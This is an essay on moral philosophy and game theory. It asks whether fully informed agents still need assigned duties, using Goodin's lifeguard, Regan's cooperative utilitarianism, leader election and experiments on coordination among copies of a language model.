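# Why Fully Informed Agents May Still Need Assigned Responsibilities

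## Goodin's argument for assigning duties

An assigned responsibility is a duty that falls on one agent because a group has given that agent part of a job that everyone is morally responsible for. The standard example comes from the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988), who in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* describes hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer drown. Nobody is noticeably closer than the rest, noticeably better at swimming, or related to the person in the water. If they all swam out, they would get in each other's way, and several people would probably drown instead of one. But one person on the beach is the appointed lifeguard, and Goodin concludes that the duty of rescue falls on her.

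Most people will agree that the crowd needs a lifeguard, but it is harder to say why. Goodin gives two kinds of reason and does not distinguish them. One is that the bathers may know too little about the currents or about each other's swimming, in which case a crowd that knew everything could do without a lifeguard. The other is that hundreds of willing people have to end up with one rescuer, and they cannot work out which of them it should be from information about the water, however much they have.

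### General duties and special duties

A general duty is one that everyone has toward everyone, such as the duty to save a drowning person if they can. A special duty belongs to one agent alone and concerns particular people or tasks. Parents have special duties to their own children, and doctors to their own patients. Pettit and Goodin (1986), in *The Possibility of Special Duties*, trace such duties to who an agent is, whom it has ties with and what it has done, and they stress that these duties are exclusive to that agent.

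In 1988, Goodin proposed that special duties are "distributed general duties". A moral community assigns parts of its general duties to particular agents, and people then call those parts special duties. He names this the assigned responsibility model. On this model, the lifeguard's duty gets all of its moral force from the general duty to save lives, but it does not follow that anyone could work out from the general duty who the lifeguard is. Goodin says that where the general duty leaves open who should act, some further principle has to settle it, and that principle is often largely arbitrary.

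If you are the only person on the beach, or the only one who can swim, the general duty of rescue already falls on you without any appointment. On the crowded beach, the circumstances don't single anyone out, so society has to appoint someone. The town will presumably choose a good swimmer, but in Goodin's view her responsibility comes from the appointment, not from the facts that made her a sensible choice, so a bather who happens to swim faster does not acquire her job. If she turns out to be bad at it, the town should replace her, but it should not debate this during a rescue. Until the town replaces her, everyone else does better not to interfere unless she is grossly incompetent.

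Goodin returned to the subject in *The state as a moral agent* (1995), part of his book *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. There he gives responsibilities a standard form, "A ought to see to it that X", where X is a result and not a particular act of A's. The agent must at least make sure that some process will bring X about, check now and then that it is still working, and change it if it is not. The lifeguard's responsibility is to see to it that swimmers get back to the beach alive, and she may do this by swimming out, throwing a rope or sending a colleague in a boat.

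Deriving special duties in this way faces a standing objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* records the complaint that consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, have no room for genuinely special obligations, because a genuine one is a reason for its bearer in particular. Goodin more or less accepts that a special duty derived from a general duty has to give way, at least at the margins, when the general duty requires something else. This seems a serious problem for duties to mothers and friends. Goodin himself recalls William Godwin's example of a burning house with a great public benefactor and your own mother inside, and time to save only one of them. Few people can follow Godwin in leaving the mother. The objection is much weaker for lifeguards, because nobody thinks the lifeguard has a private bond with the swimmer.

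In his earlier book *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin bases special responsibilities on vulnerability. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an online essay about the book, says roughly that agents acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people are specially vulnerable to their choices or depend on them. This explains why the swimmer has a claim on somebody, but not on whom, since the swimmer is equally vulnerable to hundreds of equally able people. Goodin's remarks on children, quoted in the essay *Parental Responsibility*, leave the same gap. The child's vulnerability creates a duty that somebody must take on, but society decides who, typically but not always the biological parents. Appointing someone closes the gap. Once there is a lifeguard and everyone else stays on the sand, the swimmer depends on the lifeguard more than on anyone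 else.

### From the beach to hospitals and states

Suppose a hospital has *n* patients and every doctor gives one *n*th of his time to each of them. Each patient gets as much of the doctors' time as under the usual system, where each is assigned one doctor. Goodin thinks the patients would still be worse off, and a simple calculation supports him. With ten doctors and fifty patients, for example, the doctors would have to learn five hundred case histories between them, instead of fifty under the usual system. Goodin makes the same point about a defendant who gets a different lawyer at every court date. He grants that some doctors and lawyers are better than others, but argues that "any one is better than all at once".

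Goodin then extends the model to states. He argues that borders assign each person a state to protect them, and that a state's duties to its citizens are its share of what everyone owes to everyone. This assignment has moral force only to the extent that it works. If a refugee has no state to protect him, all states together become responsible for him. Goodin concludes that in the present world it is often wrong to put compatriots first.

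Henry Shue's *Mediating Duties* (1988), published in the same issue of *Ethics*, argues for dividing duties on the basis of cost. According to a 2021 summary, Shue holds that a duty not to violate other people's rights can bind everyone on Earth, since everyone can simply refrain. A duty to feed hungry children cannot bind everyone in the same way, because most adults could not afford to feed them all. That duty has to be divided, and separate small contributions achieve little until an institution organises them. Hundreds of bathers can all refrain from drowning the swimmer without getting in each other's way, so the crowding problem arises only for duties that require action.

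Shue also wants a division that is not arbitrary, whereas Goodin doesn't much mind an arbitrary one. I think we can reconcile their views by looking at what is at stake in their cases.

Shue's duties are burdensome, so the people who bear them have reason to ask how they are divided. The beach case mainly requires that there be one rescuer, and almost any way of choosing her will do.

### Which reasons depend on ignorance

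Goodin lists his reasons for assigning duties in a few lines and is not much concerned with which of them applies in a given case. But whether assignment would still be justified if agents were better informed depends on which reason applies.

Goodin mentions specialisation and the division of labour. People who do one job a lot get better at it, an advantage that depends on limited skill and limited time to learn. Part of this reason would remain without ignorance, because a doctor who knew all of medicine still could not be in two wards at once. Goodin also mentions information. The information a job requires comes in lumps, so half a case history is probably worth much less than half as much as a full one, and one person can process only so many cases. This reason disappears if knowledge is unlimited, because the five hundred pairings in the hospital would require no extra learning from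 doctors who already know every patient's history.

Some processes also presuppose a personal advocate for each person. Goodin's examples are the adversarial system in law and the psychology of child development, and better information affects the two quite differently. Opposing lawyers serve largely to find out what happened, so a court that already knew would need them less. A small child needs a particular champion however well informed the surrounding adults are, because the need comes from the child. The adults must still settle which of them will take that role.

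In the beach case, the problem is instead that there are too many rescuers. Every bather has the necessary skills and few enough swimmers to think about, and the person in the water will take help from anyone. Goodin's list omits this coordination reason, but it appears in the example and in a footnote, where he asks why towns put lifeguards on crowded beaches and not on empty ones. The usual answer is that more people need rescuing on a crowded beach. Goodin accepts that and adds that a crowd also contains more would-be helpers, who may harm one another unless there is an "obvious" lifesaver.

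By 1995 he was calling such cases coordination problems, citing David Lewis's 1969 work on convention. In a coordination problem, the best act for each agent depends on what the others do, and more than one combination of acts is stable. *The state as a moral agent* does not treat appointment as the only solution. A group can delegate the coordinating to a member or an outsider, or coordination can emerge by itself when everyone sees the same "obvious" point to converge on. So the beach case supports having some way to settle who goes, but leaves open whether it has to be an appointment.

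Goodin does not assume that agents have unlimited knowledge, and in places he relies on their knowledge being limited. Murakami (2025), in *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論*, a Japanese study of Goodin's theory of responsibility, explains that Goodin prefers public rules to case-by-case calculation because real people have only fragments of the relevant information and cannot work out the effects of their acts on huge numbers of people instantly and without effort. Extending his argument to fully informed agents is therefore an inference from the beach case, and it needs its own test. The inference is attractive because the bathers' problem does not seem to be ignorance about the swimmer, but a sceptic can reply that they do not know who else is about to dive in.

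### Neglect, duplication and interference

A group without assignments can fail in at least three ways. The first is neglect, where nobody does the job. "It's not my job" is a decent excuse when the job is someone else's, but Goodin points out that if nobody has the job, everyone can truthfully say it. The second is duplication, where several people do what one could have done and the extra effort is wasted, as when twenty bathers telephone for the same ambulance. The third is interference, where people's efforts hinder one another, as when those calls jam the line.

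Preventing one failure can easily cause another. Telling everyone to help prevents neglect but crowds the water with rescuers, while telling everyone to stay back keeps the water clear but lets the swimmer drown. Appointing one rescuer is attractive because it makes clear both that this person should go in and that everyone else should stay back.

Goodin has also defended the second half of that instruction as a separate duty. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, he argues that people have no general duty to help others do their duty but do have a general duty to let them do it. They owe this mainly to the people the other person's duty serves. So a bather owes it more to the swimmer than to the lifeguard to stay out of the lifeguard's way.

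### What a fully informed agent might know

Goodin's 1995 chapter counts the fear of shirkers among the coordination problems. Conscientious people fear that others will hang back and leave them to do far more than their share. To see what problems remain when nobody shirks, suppose that the bathers are common-interest agents, meaning that they all rank outcomes the same way and want only the best overall result. They want the swimmer to live and nobody else to drown, and they do not care who goes into the water or who gets the thanks.

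Suppose also that the bathers are fully informed. This can mean that they know the facts, such as where the swimmer is, how the current runs and how fast everyone on the beach can swim. It can also mean that each bather knows what the others want and how they reason from that to a decision. Or it can mean that they know what the others will do in the next ten seconds.

The useful assumption is that the bathers know all the facts and understand each other's values and reasoning perfectly, which leaves open whether they can predict one another. If they also knew from the start what the others would do, they would have very little left to solve. A bather who knows that Anna will swim out, and that nobody else will, can stay where he is. But giving him that knowledge assumes that something has already settled who goes, and the dispute is about what that something could be.

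It also matters whether the agents have common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Every bather might have read in the local paper that Anna is today's lifeguard, while believing that no one else reads the paper. Each would then know who the lifeguard is but still have reason to expect a rush into the water, and Anna could not count on a clear path. If she instead sits on a high chair in a red shirt, her role becomes common knowledge, because everyone can see her and can see the others seeing her.

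Goodin comes close to this idea in the 1995 book. He writes that where some people must act and others must stay clear, the right people may have some attribute that makes it "obvious" to everyone that they should act. A lifeguard's chair and shirt are such attributes, though they have nothing to do with how well anyone swims. Whether bathers without such a mark could get the same result through knowledge and reasoning alone is a question for game theory.

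## Why full knowledge does not settle who acts

### The two-rescuer game

Suppose Anna and Ben are the only two people on Goodin's beach. They swim equally well and stand equally close to the water. Either can rescue the swimmer alone, but if both go, they will get in each other's way and the swimmer will drown. The swimmer will also drown if neither goes. Anna and Ben are common-interest agents, so each outcome has the same value for both, 1 if the swimmer lives and 0 if not. They have to choose at the same moment and cannot talk first.

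| | Ben goes in | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes in | 0 | 1 |
| Anna stays | 1 | 0 |

An equilibrium is a combination of acts that no single agent could improve on by changing only its own act. "Anna goes and Ben stays" is an equilibrium because the swimmer would drown if Anna also stayed or if Ben also went. "Ben goes and Anna stays" is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both are worth exactly 1, so Anna and Ben's shared goal gives them no reason to prefer either. Learning more about the current would not help them, since neither is the better rescuer.

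*Convention for One Thought* (2026), a paper on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of convention, describes the usual textbook coordination problem, in which two players must both choose A or both choose B. Anna and Ben's case is more awkward because they have to do different things. The swimmer will drown if a rule tells everyone to go in or everyone to stay.

Anna cannot work out what Ben is about to do from what they know about the sea and about each other's values. Ben will go in if he expects her to stay, and he will stay if he expects her to go in. So she has to know what he expects of her, and that depends on what she is going to do, which is what she was trying to decide. However long she reasons, she can conclude only that he should stay if she goes and go if she stays. Both equilibria fit what they know about the sea and each other's values. If Anna does know that Ben will stay,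 something else has settled the matter, such as his habit of hanging back.

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Donald Regan (1980) finds very paradoxical the idea of agents who would each do the right thing whatever the others did. If Anna and Ben would each respond correctly to anything the other did, each one's choice would determine the other's. But they each choose only once, at the same moment, so neither has a choice to respond to yet.

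### Hodgson's utilitarians

On a real beach, Anna would shout "I'll go!" and Ben would stay where he was. In 1967 D. H. Hodgson argued that this would not work among people who were all perfectly rational act-utilitarians and all knew it. An act-utilitarian holds that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act the agent could do. Hodgson claimed that acting on this principle, even when nobody misapplies it, "would probably have worse consequences" than following more specific moral rules, as quoted in the teaching site peped's *Summary* (2015) of a reply by Peter Singer.

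His reasoning implies that, on the beach, Ben should stay back only if he expects Anna to do what she said. He knows she will keep her word only if that has the best results. Keeping it has the best results only if Ben stays back, which he will do only if he expects her to keep her word. Each has a reason to rely on the shout only if the other already does, so neither has a reason to start.

Lewis replied in 1972 that Hodgson had tacitly assumed his utilitarians could reason only from the premises in his description of the case. A perfectly rational utilitarian can also know other things, for example that people around here usually mean what they shout. If Ben knows that, he has a good utilitarian reason to stay back, which gives Anna one to go in.

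This seems right as far as it goes, but *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that such replies presuppose the expectations they need to explain. Refuting Hodgson would require showing that promise-keeping and truth-telling could start in a society of ideal utilitarians, not just that they could continue once they existed.

Singer and J. L. Mackie tried to explain how communication could start. Singer thought that a hearer with no reason to believe a statement also has no reason to think it a lie, so even a slight inclination to believe it would grow as each party took account of it. Mackie imagined two people about to collide on a pavement, one of whom calls "Go to your left!" He thought the other would surely obey, since he can see that they both want to get past. Regan answers that the hearer can also ignore the noise. In a world where nobody yet used speech to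 communicate, the hearer would have more reason to think the caller was exercising his voice than giving an instruction.

Regan also disagrees with Hodgson, who held that act-utilitarians cannot make use of agreements. Regan holds only that they may be unable to, depending on facts about them other than their act-utilitarianism. If people generally keep agreements, each has reason to keep his own, but if people generally ignore them, one more kept agreement will hardly change what anybody expects. Regan's is the most defensible of the three positions, and it is compatible with Lewis's. A shout works on the beach because people have meant what they shouted in the past, and nobody could work out that history from the swimmers' positions and a shared wish to save lives.

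### Whiff and Poof

If Anna and Ben each do the best thing available given what the other does, the swimmer lives. Their difficulty is working out what that is. The problem is worse in Regan's best-known example, where two agents can each do the best thing available given what the other does and still do badly together.

Whiff and Poof are the only two agents in the moral universe. Each has a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. The numbers measure how good the resulting state of the world is.

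| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, neither could have done better, since either one's not pushing would have turned 10 into 0. Now suppose that neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, 6 would have become 0, so Whiff did the right thing by act-utilitarian standards, and so did Poof. Both have followed the principle, yet the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed. Regan says that act-utilitarianism is "indeterminate" in such cases, because agents can all satisfy it in more than one way, with results of different value.

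Ignorance does not explain this. Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, notes that Regan's book deals only with "fully objective" theories, on which an agent's obligations depend on his situation and not on his possibly mistaken beliefs about it. If Whiff knows for certain that Poof will not push, that knowledge makes it right for Whiff not to push, and the same holds for Poof. Full knowledge of each other's behaviour can therefore keep two agents in the worse equilibrium.

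Many readers will think that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. Mackie argued roughly that, because the players are on the same side and know it, they will rationally choose the acts that lead to the best outcome. Regan agrees that they should obviously both push, but denies that act-utilitarianism makes this obvious. The principle assesses what one agent does, taking everyone else's behaviour as given, whereas pushing is obvious only when we think about what the pair should do together.

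One failed attempt to repair the principle is to argue that Whiff and Poof are in exactly the same position, so whatever is right for one is right for the other, and both should push because that is better than neither pushing. Regan replies with a game in which both pushing is worth 3, one pushing alone is worth 4, and neither pushing is worth 0. On this argument, both should still push, although the result would be better if only one did. The argument doesn't help on the beach either, because it would have both rescuers enter the water or neither.

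The other attempt is to treat the partner as equally likely to do either thing. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3, so both push, which is the best outcome. But this result depends on the particular numbers. Regan changes one of them, so that Whiff pushing alone is worth 5 instead of 0. Whiff still pushes, since pushing is now worth 7.5 to him and not pushing 3. Poof does not push, since pushing is worth 5 to him and not pushing 5.5. Together they get 5, half of what they could have had. For Anna and Ben, the same method gives an even chance of a rescue whichever they do, so it gives them no reason to choose one option over the other.

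### Cooperative utilitarianism

Regan's remedy is a theory he calls co-operative utilitarianism, under which each agent should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best results possible, given how those who are not co-operating behave.

He sets this out in five steps. First, the agent is ready to do his part in the best joint plan, whatever it turns out to be. Second, he works out who else is willing to co-operate and understands the situation. Third, he works out how everyone else is behaving. Fourth, he identifies the best pattern of behaviour for the co-operators, given what the others are doing. Fifth, he does his own part in it. If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, they both push and get 10. If Poof is selfish and will not push whatever happens, Whiff is the only co-operator, so he does not push and gets the 6.

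The theory is attractive because it has a property that Regan calls adaptability. The agents who satisfy the theory, however many or few, are sure to produce the best results open to them as a group. Regan proves that a theory cannot be adaptable if it only specifies which act is right. It must include a way of deciding, because the agents have to take account of one another as decision-makers.

Working out who is co-operating is the hard part. Suppose Poof is willing but mistakenly concludes that the best plan is for Whiff to push alone. Whiff follows all five steps correctly, pushes, and the result is 0. So Whiff should check Poof's reasoning for errors. But Poof may then make his error while checking Whiff's reasoning, and each further check adds another chance to go wrong. Regan produces a procedure that he shows is neither circular nor infinite. Each agent goes round a loop, dropping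 anyone who has made a mistake, until those who remain all stop at the same time and act. He concedes that the theory cannot fully explain how the agents stop together, so the procedure contains a small coordination problem of its own.

A more serious problem for Anna and Ben is that Regan's procedure assumes a single best plan. When there are several, he suggests that each agent provisionally pick one, check whether the others have picked the same one, and repeat the process if they haven't. He admits that this is "not even remotely practical" in most cases. It also requires each agent to have a correct belief about what the others have picked, which Anna and Ben lack on the beach.

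### Team reasoning

Whiff and Poof are in what game theorists call a Hi-Lo game. Natalie Gold, in a handbook chapter on collective intentionality, describes it as a puzzle for standard game theory. "Both high" and "both low" are equilibria, "both high" is strictly better for both players, and it seems clear that they should play high. Yet the theory gives no grounds for recommending high, because each player's best choice depends on what the other will do.

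Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed an answer, the theory of team reasoning. An ordinary player asks "What should I do?" and has to start by guessing what the other player will do. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", looks for the best combination of acts for the whole team, and then does her part in it. For Whiff and Poof, the best combination is that both push. This closely resembles Regan's later steps, though Regan cares more about how each agent finds out who is on the team.

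This changes who the question is about but not the values of the outcomes. *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning* contrasts this with theories that explain co-operation by transforming the payoffs, for example by supposing that people care about a fair distribution as well as their own gains. Changing the payoffs would not help Whiff and Poof, because they already want exactly the same thing, and making them more generous would leave both equilibria in place.

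Whiff should reason as a member of a team only if Poof is doing so too, so a sceptic may fairly object that team reasoning assumes what it should prove. This is why Regan spends so many pages on identifying co-operators. But even if Anna and Ben meet all the theory's conditions, it doesn't settle which of them should act. Each asks what the two of them should do, and correctly answers that exactly one of them should go in. Team reasoning can select the better of two unequal equilibria, but the two best combinations here are equally good, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

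### Salience and precedent

In practice people break such ties all the time. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling explained that they settle on the option that stands out to them and that they expect to stand out to others. Regan borrows this idea for his own theory. Two people who must write down the same word, "heads" or "tails", will usually both write "heads". Regan is confident that two baseball fans asked to name the same player out of Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Sandy Koufax will both say Koufax, who was a pitcher while the other two were great hitters. Koufax is the obvious choice only because the fans are trying to agree, whether or not either would have named him if asked alone.

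An option can even be worth choosing because it stands out, although it is not the best. Regan gives the example of two people with the same three options, who score 2 if both choose the first, 3 if both choose the second or both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. Nothing distinguishes the second option from the third, so if they aim for a 3, they match only half the time and score 1.5 on average. They do better if both choose the first option, which stands out because it is the only one that scores 2.

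Precedent is another such cue, and it works for people who have to do different things. If Anna happened to go in last time while Ben stayed, both can do the same again. Lewis built his theory of convention on precedent. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces that theory to Schelling's games of pure coordination, and *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003) notes that Lewis is also widely credited with first formulating common knowledge. In Lewis's account, a group has a convention when it has settled into one solution to a recurring coordination problem, though another would have worked, and this is common knowledge. The foreword to Lewis's *Convention* calls "a certain indifference" the keynote, since the red light could have meant "go".

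No two rescuers are exactly alike, but their differences may not settle who should act, because the outcomes can still be equally good. Anna may be a hand's breadth nearer the water than Ben, and both will know it. If either would reach the swimmer in good time, Anna's position makes the result no better and can only serve as a cue. There are many other possible cues, since Ben may be older, taller and standing on the left. Both know all these facts, but they still need to know which one counts. Regan thinks perceptive co-operators can get a lot of use out of cues, but he says there can be no general theory of what is a cue and what isn't.

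Suppose it becomes the custom on this beach that the person nearest the water goes in. Even if everyone expects the custom to continue, that alone does not create a duty. In *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, Guala (2013) describes Lewis conventions as intrinsically non-normative and argues that Lewis's theory therefore misses a crucial part of real-world conventions. On the beach, however, people already have a general duty to save lives. Once everyone else expects Anna to go and stays back, she is the one whose going will save the swimmer, so she ought to go and Ben ought not to. She has acquired something very like a special duty without anyone assigning it to her.

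The custom is rather fragile. If Anna freezes one afternoon and Ben goes in instead, neither can be sure what to expect the next day, whereas a lifeguard who freezes is still the lifeguard until the town replaces her. Anna also has less to do under the custom. She has to go in when she is nearest, while Goodin's lifeguard has to see to it that swimmers get back alive, which includes watching the water when nobody is in trouble. So salience and precedent can do one part of an appointment's job, which is to select one person out of several, and an appointment has no special power of its own in that part. The high chair and the red shirt make one person stand out to fully informed bathers in the same way that "heads" stands out to two people with pencils, except that the town put the chair and shirt there on purpose.

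### When knowing everything is enough

Informed agents sometimes need no cue. Regan describes a lawn that people have 1,000 occasions in a year to cross, and that is best used if they cross it 100 times. If everyone gained equally from crossing, choosing the 100 would be another tie, with an enormous number of equally good options. Usually, though, some people gain more because they are in a hurry, or do less damage because they are barefoot. Each person can then cross only if fewer than 100 others have a better case for crossing. Regan does not expect real people to achieve the best pattern exactly, since they can only estimate how their case ranks. People who knew all the gains and damage could achieve it without anyone issuing permits, provided that no two cases were equal at the cut-off.

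The agents would also have to be sure of one another's motives and reasoning. Whiff and Poof have a single best combination, but Poof will not push his button if he wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish. He may also not push it if he knows Whiff is well-meaning but thinks that Whiff takes *him* to be selfish. Regan doubts that anyone can hold the whole infinite series of beliefs about beliefs. He thinks agents can co-operate with only the first few, as long as nobody has a false belief later in the series. Whiff also has to know how Poof will reason, and not only that Poof wants the best result, because an act-utilitarian Poof wants that too and can still end up with the outcome worth 6.

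Full knowledge is therefore guaranteed to settle who acts when exactly one combination of acts is best and it is common knowledge that everyone will work out which combination that is and do their part in it. Whiff and Poof meet this condition if it is common knowledge between them that both are team reasoners. Anna and Ben cannot meet it, however well they know each other, because two combinations are tied for best.

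## How identical agents can divide tasks

Anna and Ben are different people, and one of them may be more likely to hang back. Suppose instead that they reason in exactly the same way and see exactly the same things. Then whatever convinces Anna to go into the water will also convince Ben, and whatever makes her leave it to him will make him leave it to her, so they will either both go in or both stay on the sand.

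Engineers often build robots and software agents that are more alike than any two people. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two identical robots midway between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. In this symmetric setup, any strategy that sends one robot to a bay sends the other to the same bay. The AI agents on a team are often copies of one language model, and in one compiler project, 16 such agents fixed the same bug.

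### Why a ring cannot choose a leader

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical processors in a symmetric network cannot elect exactly one of themselves as leader if they are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. The bathers in the beach problem face the same difficulty.

Suppose five processors form a ring, and each can exchange messages only with its two neighbours. They have no names, run the same program and start in the same state. *Leader Election*, a set of university lecture notes, goes through a single round, in which every processor sends messages, receives messages and then computes its next state. Because the processors start alike, they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages, do the same computation and finish in the same state. The same is true of every later round, so if one processor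 ever declares itself leader, all five do so in the same round.

The proof still works if every processor knows how many others there are and can send any number of messages. For example, if Anna and Ben both shout "I'll go!" at the same moment, and then both withdraw at the same moment, they still haven't settled who will go.

Real messages rarely travel in perfect step, and a small delay will often make the processors differ, but they cannot rely on this. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* shows that even when messages are not synchronised, no algorithm is sure to finish and elect a leader. Whenever one processor takes a step, the others may take the same step next, which makes them all alike again.

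Angluin's result depends on the processors being nameless, symmetrically placed and deterministic. Dropping any one of these conditions can let them choose a leader. If the processors have different numbers for names, they can compare them and make the processor with the highest number the leader, provided they all use that rule. If the network is a star instead of a ring, the processor in the middle has more neighbours than the rest, and a shared rule can make it leader. If the processors need not be deterministic, they can toss coins to break the symmetry.

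Agents can use position to divide quite complicated jobs. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players on a nine-by-nine board decide, without talking, who gets each of several discs. If they agree about a disc, its owner scores its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Five discs can be divided between the players in 32 ways, and the rule "the nearer player takes it" picks out one of them, unless a disc is equally near to both. Against recorded human choices, the language model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a program that follows this rule.

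### How well chance does

Agents with no names and no difference in position have to rely on chance. They need a symmetric strategy, which is a rule of action that is the same for every agent and may involve chance. Suppose that each of N bathers goes in with probability p. The probability that Anna goes and the other N − 1 stay is p(1 − p)^(N−1). Any of the N bathers could be the one who goes, so the probability of exactly one rescuer is

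Np(1 − p)^(N−1).

The slope of this expression has the same sign as 1 − Np, so the chance of success rises until p reaches 1/N and falls after that. The best rule is therefore for each bather to go with probability 1/N, so that one goes on average. The table shows what happens when everyone follows this rule.

| Bathers | Exactly one goes | Nobody goes | Several go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
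| 10 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

Assigning one rescuer who does her job gives a 100% success rate in every row. When bathers choose by chance, the success rate levels off at about 37% as the crowd grows, so large crowds do only slightly worse than medium-sized ones. Even with the best value of p, a large crowd sends nobody about a third of the time and several rescuers about a quarter of the time. Better reasoning cannot improve these figures, because every symmetric strategy for bathers who choose once and independently amounts to choosing a value of p.

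Randomising independently also works less well than assigning roles in milder cases. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a game in which two players each choose Go or Defer. They get −1 each if both go and 3 each if both defer. If only one goes, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2. When a signal randomly assigns them opposite roles, each player averages 4. Self-interested players who randomise independently settle on going half the time and average 2.5. Common-interest agents could raise this to 3.17 by going only one time in six, which is still less than with the signal.

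Agents can recover much of the loss if they can try again. Suppose that ten bathers choose at random whether to step forward, instead of diving in, then look round and step back unless exactly one has moved. They succeed 39% of the time in the first round, 91% of the time within five rounds and over 99% of the time within ten. If a round takes three seconds and the swimmer can last a minute, choosing at random works almost as well as having a lifeguard. But each round has to take little time and effort, and the bathers have to be able to see its result. If they discover one another only when they collide in the water, they cannot try again.

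Agents who will meet again can also find an assignment by chance and keep it. In *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011), agents without a common ranking each pick a ranking of the group at random and act on it for a trial period. Two agents pick the same ranking half the time. After enough trials, each agent keeps the ranking that brought the best average reward and moves on to the next best if the reward later drops. Once their rankings match, the agents have an assignment and no longer need to choose at random.

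If identical agents can also communicate, they can divide tasks after one round of messages. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), each agent drew a random number and showed it to the others, and the numbers ranked the team. In a game that two agents win only by choosing different actions, agents using this ranking won every time, while deterministic methods won about 50% of the time. Three agents guessing at random would pick three different tasks in 6 of 27 cases, or 22%, but agents trained with the ranking again succeeded every time. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with ordinary random noise, the win rate in their combat tests was zero. So the random numbers help because every agent sees them and reads them the same way, which lets them serve as temporary names for the agents.

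### Dividing the work without a message

When fully informed agents have several different tasks to divide, team reasoning seems to remove the need to appoint someone to each task. Suppose Anna, Ben and a third bather, Chloe, have to swim out, fetch a rope and phone for an ambulance. They all know how many minutes each person would need for each task, and they all want the lowest total time.

| | Swim out | Fetch the rope | Phone |
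|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Swimming is everyone's quickest task, so if each person chose their quickest task, all three would be in the water. There are six ways to give each person a different task. The total time is lowest, at 9, when Anna fetches the rope, Ben swims and Chloe phones. The other five totals are between 10 and 12. Ben swims, although Anna is faster, because he is so slow at the other two tasks. All three can work this out without talking and set off at once.

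This is the best case against explicit assignment. Being alike was a problem for the processors on the ring, but it helps here because agents who calculate alike reach the same division, and each can tell which row of the table is its own. The method also adapts to changes. If Chloe sprains her ankle, everyone can see it and recalculate, whereas somebody would have to update a list of appointments.

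Suppose that Chloe is exactly as quick as Anna at everything, so that her row also reads 1, 2, 4. The lowest total is 8, with Ben swimming, but there are two ways to reach it. Anna can fetch the rope while Chloe phones, or the other way round. If each picks one of these divisions at random, half the time they will both do the same job and leave the other undone. As with the two rescuers, more information does not break the tie. They need a rule that mentions names, such as one saying that when two people tie, the one whose name comes first in the alphabet fetches the rope. If the rule is common knowledge, nobody has to assign the jobs, but the three of them cannot work the rule out from their times alone.

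Alphabetical order can also fail as a shared convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which it is. The first player can pay to remove the wall between them and reveal the animal, or can signal for free by switching a lamp on or leaving it off. Many programs used the lamp and put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit lamp meant a cat. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so a lit lamp meant a dog. Hayler and colleagues add that translation can reverse the order of the animals, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

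### Copies of one language model

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether two copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could divide work without exchanging messages. The copies had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls. They chose at the same time, and they took a target only if exactly one of them chose it. The researchers prompted each copy to work out a division from the scene and follow its own part.

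With identical prompts and the model's temperature (which controls how much chance affects its output) set to zero, the pair finished only 0.7% of episodes, or one in 150. The pair finished 92.7% when Yuan and colleagues named the copies A0 and A1, and 100% when the names were Leader and Follower.

Raising the temperature without giving the copies different names brought success to only 11–13%. Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents who draw from the same probabilities have at most a 27% chance of taking all eight targets in the minimum of four steps. But the copies had ten steps, and two agents picking evenly at random among the remaining targets would finish within that limit about 98% of the time. The copies' choices must therefore have been far from even, with both repeatedly favouring the same target.

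Names alone were not enough either. Under an ordinary prompt at temperature zero, copies named Leader and Follower still finished no episodes in the ball-collecting version. The names did not specify which balls each copy should collect, so both went for the same obvious ball, collided, and changed plans in the same way.

Asking each copy to predict the other's choice helped somewhat. At a temperature of 0.7, these pairs finished 73% of episodes, compared with 99% for pairs that worked out how to divide the tasks. Their predictions were right over 90% of the time when both had to choose the same target, but only about 30% when they had to choose different ones.

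Showing the copies different inputs worked better. When one copy saw the list of targets in reverse order, success under the ordinary prompt rose from 41% to 95%. But when the copies had to choose the same target, this change reduced success from 97% to zero.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split across 13 models and about 53,000 one-shot games. The experimenters told each model that its counterpart was the same model, and scored the results so that 0 was a standard equilibrium, 1 the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. Copies often did well when they had to match, but several of the smaller, openly available models scored below −0.5, much worse than a coin toss, when they had to differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in nearly all the two-player games. However, the experimenters queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, so the stronger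 models may have used those numbers as names.

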